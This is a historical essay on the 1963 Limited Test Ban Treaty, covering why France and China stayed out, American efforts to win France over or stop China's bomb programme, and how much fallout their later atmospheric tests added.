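Chinese diplomats meanwhile tried to limit signatures. Pakistan belonged to two Western alliances but shared China's hostility to India. Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador that China could not sign because "this treaty is targeted against us", and that the United States might give nuclear weapons to India. He asked Pakistan not to sign, or at least to sign with conditions. The ambassador answered that staying out would raise legal and technical difficulties. Pakistan would sign, but it would also declare that the treaty would become worthless unless it was followed by a ban on underground tests, a halt to the spread of nuclear weapons and eventually their destruction. Pakistan had also agreed to sign in Moscow on behalf of the Philippines, which had no relations with the Soviet Union.

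Chen Yi accepted this graciously, and he did not do much better elsewhere. Time reported in August that only Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam had joined China in formally refusing. Nepal, Ceylon, Cambodia and Indonesia were slow to commit themselves because, the magazine said, they feared angering Beijing. By late September more than 90 states had signed. The Soviet government said that the executive committee of the Afro-Asian Solidarity Organisation approved the treaty at a meeting in Nicosia, and that the Chinese delegates lobbied against the resolution but did not dare vote against it.

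China gained another reason to stay out on 23 August, when the Nationalist government on Taiwan signed the treaty. The People's Daily argued a week later that Beijing would have fallen into a "two Chinas" trap if it had signed too. Moscow replied that it did not recognise the Nationalist signature and that China's absence had given Taiwan the opportunity to sign. Beijing had refused more than three weeks before Taiwan signed, so Taiwan's signature cannot explain the refusal, but it would have made any change of mind much harder.

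### Whether China was the target

The State Department denied on 15 August that it was colluding with Moscow to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* quotes a spokesman calling the allegation propaganda. The denial was not very candid, since American officials had been sounding out Moscow about China's programme that summer. Kennedy had said publicly on 1 August that a nuclear-armed China could create the most dangerous situation since the Second World War.

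Khrushchev fairly clearly meant to use the treaty to isolate China. An American assessment in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the July negotiations predicted that he would collect as many signatures as possible for this purpose, since he could not get China to join. Hughes reached a similar conclusion in September, writing that the treaty did not slow China's weapons development but attached some blame to China for pursuing it.

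But the treaty would probably have existed without the Sino-Soviet quarrel. Clemens traces Soviet interest in a separate test ban to February 1956, when the alliance was still working and four years before Moscow withdrew its specialists from China. He also concludes that the quarrel did more to push Moscow towards agreement with the West than loyalty to its ally did to hold it back. So China was a political target of the treaty in 1963, but it was not the reason the powers had begun negotiating.

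Signing would not have ended China's programme, because China could still have produced fissile material, designed weapons and tested them underground. India did roughly this, joining the treaty in 1963 and exploding its first device underground in 1974. China could also have signed, continued its preparations and then withdrawn. Signing would mainly have slowed the programme. China's crews had no experience of underground testing, and it would have faced the same difficulty as France in developing a hydrogen bomb without tests in the air, but with less industry and no friendly power to help.

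### The first test

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and defended the test in the terms it had used against the treaty in the summer of 1963. In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), the government again called the treaty a "big fraud", meant to consolidate a three-power monopoly and tie the hands and feet of peace-loving countries. As proof, it cited several dozen American underground tests since the signing. It said that China would not have needed the bomb if the other powers had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. Of those powers it said, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty", and it argued that breaking their monopoly would make abolition more likely.

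It also promised that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it again proposed a world summit on abolishing them. But it now suggested a smaller first step, a pledge by nuclear powers and countries close to becoming nuclear powers not to use the weapons. It no longer demanded an immediate end to all tests. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965), an article in The China Quarterly, records that on 22 November the People's Daily ruled out joining a test ban even if it covered underground explosions. Fifteen months earlier, China had itself proposed such a ban as one of its four first measures.

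## The signatories' case for a treaty without France and China

Kennedy made the public case for the treaty in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), broadcast on 26 July, three days before de Gaulle's press conference. He said "all four nuclear powers" had an obligation to persuade other countries not to test or acquire nuclear weapons, but did not warn that France might refuse the treaty. He mentioned China only in passing and closed with a Chinese proverb about a journey of a thousand miles.

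The negotiators in Moscow had already decided to go ahead without France or China. Nobody expected China to join. The Soviet draft had named France as an original signatory, but according to the State Department, Khrushchev agreed on 15 July to leave France out after Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later.

That summer, Kennedy and his supporters in the Senate made roughly the following case for going ahead. The three powers did nearly all the testing, so they could stop most of it themselves. Other countries were too far behind for their tests to endanger the United States. A treaty open to everyone would collect so many signatures that later tests in the air would damage a country's reputation. And if an outsider's tests did become dangerous, any party could withdraw.

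### Stopping most of the tests

By July 1963 the three original parties had carried out every atmospheric test except France's four. If they stopped, almost all new fallout would stop, at least until another country began testing on a large scale.

Kennedy said the treaty would "radically reduce" the testing that both sides would otherwise do, and that atmospheric tests "befoul the air of all men and all nations" without their consent. He also warned that countries new to testing might be "less adept in limiting pollution", a danger the treaty could not remove if those countries stayed out. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), sent on 8 August, after France and China had refused to join, he claimed only that the treaty would greatly reduce the number and dangers of atmospheric tests. This was the soundest part of the case, because the benefit did not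 depend on either country joining.

### How far behind the newcomers were

Kennedy told the public in July that tests by other nations "could never be sufficient to offset" America's ability to survive a nuclear attack and destroy the attacker. In August he extended the claim to underground tests and to secret, illegal ones. He cited a report for the National Security Council which found that the American and Soviet tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. Those tests included the huge Soviet series of 1961 and 1962, so a few French or Chinese tests were unlikely to change the balance either.

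Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators on 13 August that the United States had "tens of thousands" of warheads and more than 500 missiles, a force that would grow to 1,700 by 1966, according to Real Time 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. He was comparing the United States with the Soviet Union, which he said had only a fraction as many missiles. The gap with France was far wider, since its first nuclear force was to have about 40 bombers. The Federation of American Scientists argued that neither France nor China posed an immediate military threat, and that this made it a good time to work on stopping the spread of weapons.

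But a country that does not threaten the American deterrent can still be dangerous. Kennedy said in the July address that a single thermonuclear bomb, launched "by a madman or by an enemy" from a large or a small nation, could release more destructive power on one city than all the bombs of the Second World War. A week later he warned the public about a nuclear-armed China. His argument about the strategic balance showed that the United States could safely stop testing in the air while others continued, but not that their bombs would be harmless.

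Kennedy's reassurances to the Senate also bore out the complaint from de Gaulle and the Chinese government that the treaty suited countries that were already ahead. He said that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other nation and would use it to maintain its arsenal, and that the American position had been strong enough in 1959 to make a limited ban desirable and still was.

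### The rush to sign

The original parties made signing easy by letting governments sign in Washington, London or Moscow. The *Draft Statement for Senator Humphrey*, prepared for one of the treaty's leading supporters, explains that none of the three governments had to accept papers from a regime it did not recognise. East Germany could therefore sign in Moscow while the United States continued to deny that it was a state. This kept disputes over recognition from reducing the number of signatories.

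Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets* listed 28 countries that had agreed to sign before the ceremony on 5 August, including India, Israel, Japan, Italy and Canada, and reported that about 50 more were interested. According to Time's *The Nonsigners*, ambassadors were queuing in all three capitals later that month, and the State Department eventually expected more than 100 signatures. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) put the number at more than 90 by 12 September.

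Time was unimpressed by the 28 countries because none had nuclear weapons and it thought all but a handful never would. De Gaulle had made the same point with his joke about people who promise not to swim the Channel. Time said Israel was working on a bomb and wanted to look as peace-loving as Egypt, while East Germany wanted to be treated as a sovereign state. But Kennedy was interested in the few countries that might get nuclear weapons. In March he had said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them in the 1970s. He told the Senate that "many other potential testers" would sign, and India, Israel, Japan and West Germany did.

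American officials also hoped that the signatures would put pressure on countries that stayed out. John Pastore, a Democratic senator, told the director of the CIA, John McCone, that the treaty might give the Chinese a "moral inhibition" against testing (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum for the Record*, 1963). Kennedy made the related argument in public that atmospheric testing led many countries to regard all nuclear powers as "equally evil", and that ending it would help them "see the world more clearly". If he was right, the signatories would improve their reputations whatever France and China did.

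Staying out of the treaty did France some diplomatic harm at once. Spain signed although it had no diplomatic relations with Moscow. West Germany signed after Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, went to Bonn to reassure its government. *Time* reported that West Germany's decision galled de Gaulle most, because he had been courting Bonn as a partner. *Le Figaro*, a Paris newspaper, wrote that Khrushchev regarded France as negligible even with atomic weapons.

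### What Khrushchev gained

In CBS News' *The Test Ban Treaty*, televised on 3 September 1963, Harriman gave three explanations for the Soviet change of mind, while admitting that "one can only guess". He said that Khrushchev had been determined to avoid a nuclear war since the Cuban crisis, that the arms race was costing him too much, and that he was quarrelling with the Chinese. Harriman called the quarrel "perhaps the controlling reason" for the timing.

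Harriman had been blunter in his telegram from Moscow on 18 July, in which he predicted Khrushchev's drive for signatures. He thought Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was the battle with the Chinese, especially over the leadership of the world Communist movement. He expected the signatures to leave China alone on a subject that was "highly emotional" for "underdeveloped nations". These countries had no tests to give up and good reason to dislike fallout. By signing, Khrushchev could side with them and leave China to explain its refusal. He called the signings "a referendum on all continents". Afghanistan, Ethiopia, India, Senegal and Somalia were among the first 28 countries to agree. *Foreign Radio and Press Reaction to the Moscow Nuclear Test Ban Agreement* (1963), by FBIS, the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noted that Soviet coverage dwelt overwhelmingly on the favourable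 reaction abroad.

The plan did not work perfectly. Fidel Castro, still angry that Khrushchev had withdrawn the missiles from Cuba, delayed his answer for weeks. France also refused to sign, so China was not the only important country outside the treaty.

Khrushchev also gained in Europe. According to the National Security Archive (2003), Soviet leaders feared an independent West German bomb and an American plan for a NATO nuclear force at sea that would include West Germany. By signing the treaty, West Germany, the country that worried them most, promised not to test in the atmosphere. East Germany was also able to sign as a state.

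The economic motive is harder to assess. Harriman estimated that Soviet workers were half as productive as American ones, which made the arms race a heavier burden for the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev had told him he wanted to spend more on fertiliser and synthetic fibres. The New York Review of Books argued that the same shortage of resources had led Moscow first to put missiles in Cuba and later to accept the test ban. But the treaty allowed underground tests, which cost more, and did not limit the number of weapons, so it could have saved much money only by leading to further agreements. The shortage is therefore a weak explanation for why Khrushchev wanted this treaty, though it may explain why he wanted better relations with the United States.

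J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, suggested that Moscow also wanted the treaty because the tests of 1961 and 1962 had convinced Soviet scientists they were roughly level with the Americans. He saw the quarrel with China as a reason to trust Moscow. In the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a copy of the Congressional Record for 11 September, he argues that the Soviet Union would hardly have damaged its relations with China so badly for a document it meant to break. This was a good argument, because China's refusal made Soviet compliance more likely. If Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to shame China before the rest of the world, he would lose that advantage by breaking it.

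### Leaving the treaty

The original parties had recently dealt with an outsider's tests. Fulbright reminded the Senate that France had begun testing in 1960, during the moratorium, and had never promised not to. After the French tests began, the Soviet government warned that further ones might compel it to resume its own testing, which it did in September 1961. The French tests were probably more of an excuse than a cause, since Khrushchev was also under pressure from his military and in the middle of a crisis over Berlin.

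The treaty made it harder for a signatory to use another state's test as an excuse to resume its own. In June 1963 Kennedy had pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Taken literally, that pledge would have ended with a single French test in the air. Under the treaty, a government could withdraw only if it decided that the test endangered its supreme interests, and it then had to give three months' notice.

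Fulbright called the withdrawal clause "very lenient". Kennedy told the Senate in August that the United States would be ready to resume atmospheric tests "if the actions of others so require", a condition broad enough to include French and Chinese tests. His formal promises were narrower. In the *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), dated 10 September, he gave eight assurances, including vigorous underground testing, readiness to resume atmospheric tests if anyone violated or abrogated the treaty, and action if Cuba were used to get round it. He did not name France or China, whose tests would not violate a treaty they had never joined.

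Senators who opposed the treaty discussed China mainly as a cover for Soviet cheating. In an exchange between Strom Thurmond and Russell Long, both opponents, one of them said the Russians could "use China for their cheating". Vance Hartke, a supporter, raised a similar worry with Fulbright, that Moscow might give China weapons and supervise the tests. Fulbright answered that this would be a clear violation, that American experts were sure they would detect it, and that the United States could then withdraw.

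Thurmond also doubted that the United States could stay ready to test. He quoted Kennedy's own statement of March 1962 that keeping laboratories on standby had proved "impossible of execution". A lack of readiness was a serious problem if the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing after months of secret preparation. It mattered much less for France and China, whose programmes were so far behind that the United States would have had years to respond.

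### Missing the next two nuclear powers

Many commentators abroad saw that the treaty was weaker without France and China. In the reactions that FBIS collected by 29 July, West German newspapers and politicians said the ban's effect would depend on those two countries. Klaus Mehnert, a West German television commentator, thought the three powers were giving up little, since they had plenty of bombs and could still test underground. He saw little hope that the treaty would stop the French or Chinese programmes. The Italian newspaper *Il Tempo* wrote that nobody could negotiate world peace with Khrushchev alone, because "one must meet Mao as well". African commentators welcomed the treaty but regretted that France and China were staying out.

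Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty "cannot wholly prevent the spread of nuclear arms", but he called it an "opening wedge" because its parties would not help others to test in the air and could go on to negotiate further limits. Some of his advisers doubted that it would limit the spread even partly, because a country could develop a bomb by testing underground. According to the National Security Archive, they still thought it "was worth a try". Kennedy unintentionally gave another reason for doubt when he said that the Hiroshima bomb had needed only one test.

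His better reply was to ask what would happen without a treaty. France and China would test either way. If the three powers waited for them to join, the three would keep testing too, and so might the countries now preparing to sign. Waiting would also have given Paris and Beijing a veto over an agreement they did not want. This answers the objection on fallout but is weaker on the spread of weapons, because other governments might see France and China openly defy the treaty and conclude that they could do the same.

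### Which forecasts came true

McCone thought a French refusal would wreck the talks. After a meeting at the State Department on 21 July, he warned Rusk that the negotiations "would go out the window" if de Gaulle took a fixed position at his press conference. De Gaulle did take one, but the three governments still signed the treaty a week later.

Kennedy correctly predicted that the treaty would not be "quickly broken". None of the original parties went back to atmospheric testing, although France and China tested in the air for years afterwards. None withdrew either, because none judged that those tests put its supreme interests at risk, which was the treaty's condition for withdrawal. Countries signed as the State Department had expected, and 108 joined in the following years. The opponents' fear that Moscow would test through China proved wrong, and the Soviet Union and China grew still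 more hostile to each other.

Pastore's "moral inhibition" did not hold China back for long, if at all. Testing in the air did damage a country's reputation to some extent. An editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record in 1973 criticised Washington and Moscow for their underground tests but called France and China "even more offensive". By then, the French and Chinese governments had put up with such criticism for years.

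## Whether France or China could have been brought in or stopped in 1963

Kennedy tried to bring France in and to stop China before he went ahead without them. In July 1963 he wrote to de Gaulle offering talks on American help that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. De Gaulle refused the treaty four days after the letter arrived. Kennedy also had Harriman ask Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme, or let the United States do so, but Khrushchev would not seriously discuss China.

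### What de Gaulle had already turned down

In December 1962, after meeting Macmillan at Nassau in the Bahamas, Kennedy had already offered de Gaulle Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, on the terms Britain had just accepted. Over lunch on his yacht, he told the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, that he wanted to help both countries acquire "an effective nuclear capability" (Alphand 1962, *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville*). In return, the missiles would come under NATO, except when the owner's supreme national interest was at stake.

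De Gaulle called the proposal "interesting and important" but reminded Kennedy of France's "national imperatives", according to Time's *The Cautious Amorist*. French warheads weighed 1,543 pounds, twice what a Polaris could carry, so France would have needed help to make smaller ones and to design the submarines. De Gaulle publicly rejected the offer on 14 January 1963.

American officials disagreed about whether nuclear help could win concessions from France. At an earlier White House meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting*, McNamara complained that France would not cooperate on NATO's nuclear plans or help pay for keeping American forces in France. He thought France might change these policies in return for nuclear help, and that Washington should find out. Kennedy doubted that the British government could face the political consequences.

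The test ban gave Kennedy a reason to try again. On 14 June 1963 he had Charles Bohlen, his ambassador in Paris, tell Couve de Murville that any ban would have to take account of "the needs of France" if France was to join. According to the State Department, Couve de Murville found this interesting. Speaking only for himself, Bohlen added that if France gave up technical advances by joining, the United States would be prepared to discuss how it could help.

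Soviet reservations made the matter more pressing. On 15 July Khrushchev assured the Western negotiators that he would sign without France, but he reserved the Soviet position in case France stayed out. He said that position would depend partly on whether France tested underground or in the air (Harriman, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*). A week later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said that before the treaty took effect Moscow would announce that it would have to "examine situation" if France engaged in certain actions (Harriman, in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*). Washington had its own reservation about China, so each side was hinting that the other's ally, or former ally, might wreck the treaty.

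### Ball's case against an offer

George Ball, the under-secretary of state, tried to stop the new offer. *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* begins with the arguments for making it. The first was that de Gaulle would sign only if he got the technology he would otherwise gain from testing, and the second was that if he went on testing, the Soviet Union would have an excuse to withdraw from the test ban. The third was that it was unfair to obstruct a French programme that dated from 1955 when the United States had helped the British one. The last two were that Khrushchev could hardly complain, since he already recognised France as a nuclear power, and that Kennedy had already shown he was willing to help France when he offered it the Nassau terms.

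Ball granted that these arguments had weight, then disputed the one about Soviet withdrawal. The American negotiators in Moscow thought the Soviet Union very much wanted the treaty. Khrushchev hoped to keep nuclear weapons away from China and West Germany and to turn other countries against the Chinese, and a French test would not change either aim. He also could not easily persuade the world that a French test endangered the Soviet Union's supreme interests, as the draft's withdrawal clause required. Ball wrote that "the rotten eggs would fall, with considerable precision, on France", and he expected Moscow to join loudly in the protests and stay in the treaty.

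He was right, since the Soviet Union stayed in the treaty throughout the French tests. If Kennedy had been sure in July 1963 that it would stay, he would not have had his main reason for making the offer.

Ball thought American help to France would anger Moscow far more than French tests would. He expected charges of bad faith, which many countries would believe, and renewed Chinese demands for the same help from the Soviet Union. The Chinese demands were a smaller danger than he suggested, because Moscow had already cut off such help and could have refused again with little further harm. But the American offer would have given China excellent propaganda, and Ball predicted that Beijing would accuse white Western nations of sharing the bomb only with one another.

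Ball worried most about West Germany. He argued that by signing the treaty, the Germans would in effect accept permanent non-nuclear status just as the United States was helping de Gaulle gain a privileged position in Europe. Ball believed the years between the wars had shown that Germany became dangerous when it was isolated and had a grievance. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, was due to leave office in October, and nobody knew how his successors would behave. Ball also expected the help to continue after France had what it needed to avoid testing, and to grow into a lasting partnership like the one with Britain, which the Germans would find harder to bear each year. He thought other allies would conclude that the way to deal with the Americans and British was "to be beastly to them".

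He would have accepted all this if a French force had been useful to the United States, but he thought the opposite. De Gaulle wanted nuclear weapons for the occasions when Washington would not use its own, so the force would exist largely to frustrate American policy. Delay and rising costs might make him more cooperative. Ball also hoped that a Labour government in Britain would phase out the British force, provided the United States was not helping France. (Labour won the election of 1964 and kept it.)

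If Kennedy insisted on an offer, Ball wanted the terms stated at the start. De Gaulle would have to assign his force to NATO at least as firmly as Britain had assigned its Polaris missiles. In a draft of the letter to de Gaulle, the United States offered only to explore "alternative means by which the necessary technical information could be made available". Ball called this a "come-on". He thought it might soften de Gaulle's remarks at his press conference on 29 July, but would make him angrier when he learned the conditions, possibly while the Senate was still debating the treaty. Ball preferred to wait until most of the world had signed, then approach de Gaulle together with the other European allies. He thought pressure from them and from France's former colonies in Africa would make it hard for de Gaulle to keep refusing. He was too hopeful, since de Gaulle kept refusing for the rest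 of his presidency.

### The letter and the answer

Kennedy sent the letter anyway. Bohlen had warned from Paris that the French might hold the offer's "fuzziness" against the United States if the help turned out to be narrow, but at a White House meeting on 23 July Kennedy decided not to make the wording more precise. He also cut a sentence about not dismaying the allies, because he thought any mention of them would be "a red rag to the General" (State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*). That sentence had been the closest the letter came to hinting at Ball's condition.

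Kennedy's letter reached the Élysée Palace on 25 July, the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. He wrote that the split between Moscow and Beijing was now definite and that a common Western front could make a vital difference. He acknowledged that signing would end one of the ways France acquired information about nuclear weapons, and said the United States would therefore explore "alternatives which might make French testing in these three environments unnecessary". He did not describe any alternative or mention NATO, and he no longer referred to supplying technical information. He asked de Gaulle to reserve judgement until the three Western governments had talked.

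This was little to weigh against a programme France had already worked on for years. De Gaulle would have had to postpone his decision for talks whose subject Kennedy had not defined, with a government whose last offer he had rejected six months before. He announced his refusal at a press conference on 29 July. He also spoke there about a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc, which Khrushchev wanted, and said France would not accept a deal that others made "above her head", as Time reported. He was talking about the pact, but the same objection applied to the test ban treaty, which three other governments had negotiated without him.

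Kennedy told reporters on 1 August that he had received no response except de Gaulle's remarks at the press conference, but he went further than the letter had. According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*, he said categorically that France counted as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed the US government to share nuclear information with an ally that already had nuclear weapons. Until then only Britain had received such information. The law was therefore no longer the main obstacle. Kennedy said the difficulty was how the West organised its defence, on which he and de Gaulle disagreed, and recalled that France had found the Nassau proposal unsatisfactory.

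Ball returned to the subject a week later in his memorandum of 8 August, *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (1963). He argued that de Gaulle would accept help only if it came without political conditions, and that help on those terms would damage American interests in Europe and NATO.

### Asking Khrushchev about China

Kennedy hoped to stop China's nuclear programme, preferably with Soviet help, and did not try to persuade China to sign the treaty. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the effort from declassified American files. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban treaty was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. Harriman wrote to him the next day suggesting a bargain with the Soviet Union. The Soviets would get assurances about West Germany, which they feared, and the two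 powers would jointly force China to give up its programme, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

The obstacle to Soviet cooperation against China was the multilateral force, the NATO nuclear fleet that Washington was planning. In May, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, suggested a private exchange about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained about the fleet and would not discuss China. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, concluded that Moscow would never act against China unless Washington dropped or greatly changed the plan. He prepared a paper setting out steps that ranged from political persuasion, led by Moscow, to joint American and Soviet air strikes. Kennedy suggested giving up the fleet at a cabinet meeting shortly before Harriman left. Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and Kennedy dropped the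 idea.

On 21 June William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, said that the United States and the Soviet Union could manage China between them, if need be by "an accidental drop" on its nuclear sites. Government editors cut the remark from the official record, but the National Security Archive published it from the diary of Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

Soon after he reached Moscow, Harriman received instructions to tell Khrushchev that even a small Chinese force "could be very dangerous to us all". He was also to explore Khrushchev's "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent the Chinese programme. He had no concession to offer in exchange. On 18 July he decided to say less about the spread of nuclear weapons in general, partly because the Soviet side would respond by raising the multilateral force (Harriman,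 in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*).

When Harriman asked about China on 15 July, Khrushchev joked about it. He looked round the table, asked where the Chinese were and suggested that Harriman go to Peking, if he could get a visa. He was a little more forthcoming on 26 July, after the negotiators had initialled the treaty. According to Burr and Richelson, he said he could not agree to isolate Beijing while France was holding out. He denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that the bomb would make China "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

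Khrushchev was probably more worried than he admitted. Hughes noticed that he became evasive when asked whether China might aim its weapons at the Soviet Union. But Khrushchev could hardly plot with Washington against a communist state while defending himself against that charge. Chinese and Soviet party leaders had been holding talks in Moscow that month. According to Hughes, Khrushchev suggested instead that the United States could moderate China's behaviour by leaving Taiwan, recognising the Beijing government and admitting it to the United Nations before it had the bomb.

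### Acting alone

American officials studied the use of force against China both before and after Harriman's trip. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered a Pentagon request for ways to make China accept a test ban. Their options included diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and a nuclear strike on a selected target. They also considered rewards, including trade, food aid and membership of international organisations. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic" because China might sign under pressure and then break its word. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), Burr and Richelson comment that the chiefs had not grasped how deep the Sino-Soviet split was,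 because they still believed Moscow had more influence in Beijing than Washington did.

On 31 July, days after Khrushchev's refusal, the Pentagon asked the chiefs to plan a conventional air attack. They finished the plan in December, but it needed so many sorties that they proposed considering nuclear weapons instead.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed another way to stop China's nuclear program, in which Taiwanese commandos would raid its nuclear sites using American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments nonetheless set up a group to study such raids.

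In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most thorough study of how China's nuclear sites might be attacked. He found that destroying them completely from the air would take too many American sorties. Taiwan's air force could not do it, and the United States had no suitable agents inside China. A hundred men dropped by parachute could badly damage a site but not destroy it. A successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

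Johnson did see advantages in an attack, chiefly that India would have less reason to build a bomb. He also thought other countries might accept an attack if China were openly flouting a worldwide arms control agreement. The 1963 treaty could not provide that justification because China had not joined it, and he expected China to test a bomb before the powers could negotiate anything stronger. In an earlier study he had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, which weakened the case for running such risks to prevent one.

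A commando raid on Baotou would also have left China's more important nuclear plant untouched. American intelligence expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but the bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. The Lanzhou plant, which Johnson thought might never be completed, was producing suitable uranium by January 1964.

On 15 September 1964, with a Chinese test apparently close, Rusk, McNamara, McCone and Bundy agreed that letting the test happen was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Johnson approved the decision the same day. He was running for election as the candidate of peace and did not want a war with China. His advisers still hoped for joint action with the Soviet Union, so Bundy approached Dobrynin again on 25 September. Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either the Soviet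 Union or the United States. China tested its first bomb three weeks later.

Bundy wrote in 1988 that all this had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The contingency plans and the joint group with Taiwan show that there was serious planning, but he may have been right about the intent. Kennedy kept asking for options, but Burr and Richelson cite no order from him to carry one out.

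### What a better offer would have cost

The United States had what France needed, which is the best evidence that a better offer might have won France over. France was planning tests in the Pacific to get data on hydrogen bombs and compact warheads. American designers could have supplied that data, and France could have checked the results underground without breaking the treaty. Couve de Murville showed some interest in June, when he had heard only a phrase about a possible offer. A specific proposal then, made privately and well before de Gaulle had to speak in public, would have had a better chance than the letter of 25 July.

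But the two sides would still have disagreed about the terms. Ball and de Gaulle both saw the French force as one that France could use when the United States disagreed, which was why de Gaulle wanted it and Ball opposed helping it. The Nassau exception for supreme national interests might have hidden this difference, since it let a government take its missiles back in an emergency. But Ball expected de Gaulle to invoke it whenever he liked, and de Gaulle had already turned the formula down. An offer tied to NATO would therefore almost certainly have failed.

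Kennedy's government could have given France unconditional help but did not want to. Richard Nixon later took a different view of French nuclear weapons, and Tertrais (2011), in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, dates Nixon's decision to help the French programme to 1970. France tested in the atmosphere for another four years, so American help did not by itself end the tests. But by 1970 France already had its hydrogen bomb and had paid for its test range, while in 1963 it had neither the bomb nor a finished range. De Gaulle might have signed in return for unconditional help. He might also have taken the help and kept his freedom to test, because he distrusted any dependence on Washington. Kennedy had little reason to make the offer if Ball was right that the treaty would survive French tests.

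The United States never put together an offer for China. It did not pursue the rewards on the chiefs' list, and Khrushchev's suggestions about Taiwan and the United Nations were out of the question in American politics. Soon after Lyndon Johnson became president, a leading senator told him that even recognising Beijing was political poison. Recognition probably would not have been enough anyway, because it would not have given China the protection or the rank its leaders expected from the bomb.

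Bringing in France and stopping China also made each other harder. Helping France would have offended West Germany and made it harder to condemn a Chinese bomb. Dropping the multilateral force might have interested Moscow in restraining China, but it would also have upset the West Germans, for whose benefit Washington had largely designed it. Khrushchev gave France's refusal as his reason for not isolating China. That was partly an excuse, since he had brushed the subject aside two weeks before de Gaulle refused, and his ambassador had done so in May. Still, Robert Johnson took the link seriously, concluding in 1964 that Moscow would not support action against China unless France also accepted limits on nuclear weapons.

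## How far French and Chinese tests undid the cut in fallout

France and China exploded 63 nuclear devices in the atmosphere after the 1963 treaty took effect. Their combined yield was about 31 megatons, less than the Soviet Union had released in one explosion in October 1961. Worldwide, these tests slowed the decline in fallout for some years but undid only a small part of it. The treaty did much less for people living near the French and Chinese test sites, because the governments that ruled them had refused to join it.

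### The two programmes

France began testing in Polynesia on 2 July 1966, with a 28-kiloton device on a barge at Mururoa atoll. By September 1974 it had carried out 41 nuclear explosions there and at nearby Fangataufa, according to the UN committee's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. It set off four of the devices on barges, dropped three from aircraft, and hung the other 34 from balloons, usually 220 to 500 metres up, to keep the fireball away from the lagoon.

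France's tests in 1966 and 1967 together yielded less than 0.7 megatons. On 24 August 1968 France exploded its first hydrogen bomb, which yielded 2.6 megatons, and two weeks later it exploded another of 1.3 megatons. These two explosions account for almost two-fifths of the total yield in Polynesia. France did not test in 1969, tested eight times in 1970 and later turned to smaller devices. Its last 15 atmospheric tests, from 1972 to 1974, yielded only about 0.6 megatons in total.

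Published counts differ mainly because some include safety trials, in which a crew sets off a weapon's chemical explosive to check that an accident would not start a nuclear explosion. France carried out five of these in Polynesia. *France's Nuclear Tests* includes them, so it counts 46 tests there rather than 41. The committee's world total of 543 atmospheric tests also includes 39 safety trials and the two bombs dropped on Japan. Without these, the total is 502 nuclear test explosions. French news reports often give 193 tests for Polynesia, which includes underground tests up to 1996.

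China carried out 22 atmospheric tests at Lop Nur, in the north-western region of Xinjiang, between 16 October 1964 and 16 October 1980. Six of them were at the surface. Most of the tests were small, but six air bursts of 2.5 to 4 megatons each accounted for 18.5 megatons of the total yield of 20.7 megatons. The largest took place on 17 November 1976.

The Chinese figures are less certain than the French ones. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France have published compilations of their tests, but the committee lists none from China. It used debris that other countries had sampled in the stratosphere to estimate how much of each Chinese explosion came from fission, and it acknowledges that these estimates are partly inconsistent with one another.

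### Their share of the debris

The committee's tables allow two comparisons. The first is with every atmospheric explosion from 1945 to 1980, and the second is with what the original parties exploded in 1961 and 1962 alone, just before they stopped. (The totals for those two years include one French test, but it yielded less than a kiloton.)

| | France, 1966–74 | China, 1964–80 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
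| Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere | 41 | 22 | 63 |
| Total yield (megatons) | 10.1 | 20.7 | 30.8 |
| As a share of the world total, 440 megatons | 2.3% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Compared with 1961–62, 257 megatons | 3.9% | 8.1% | 12.0% |
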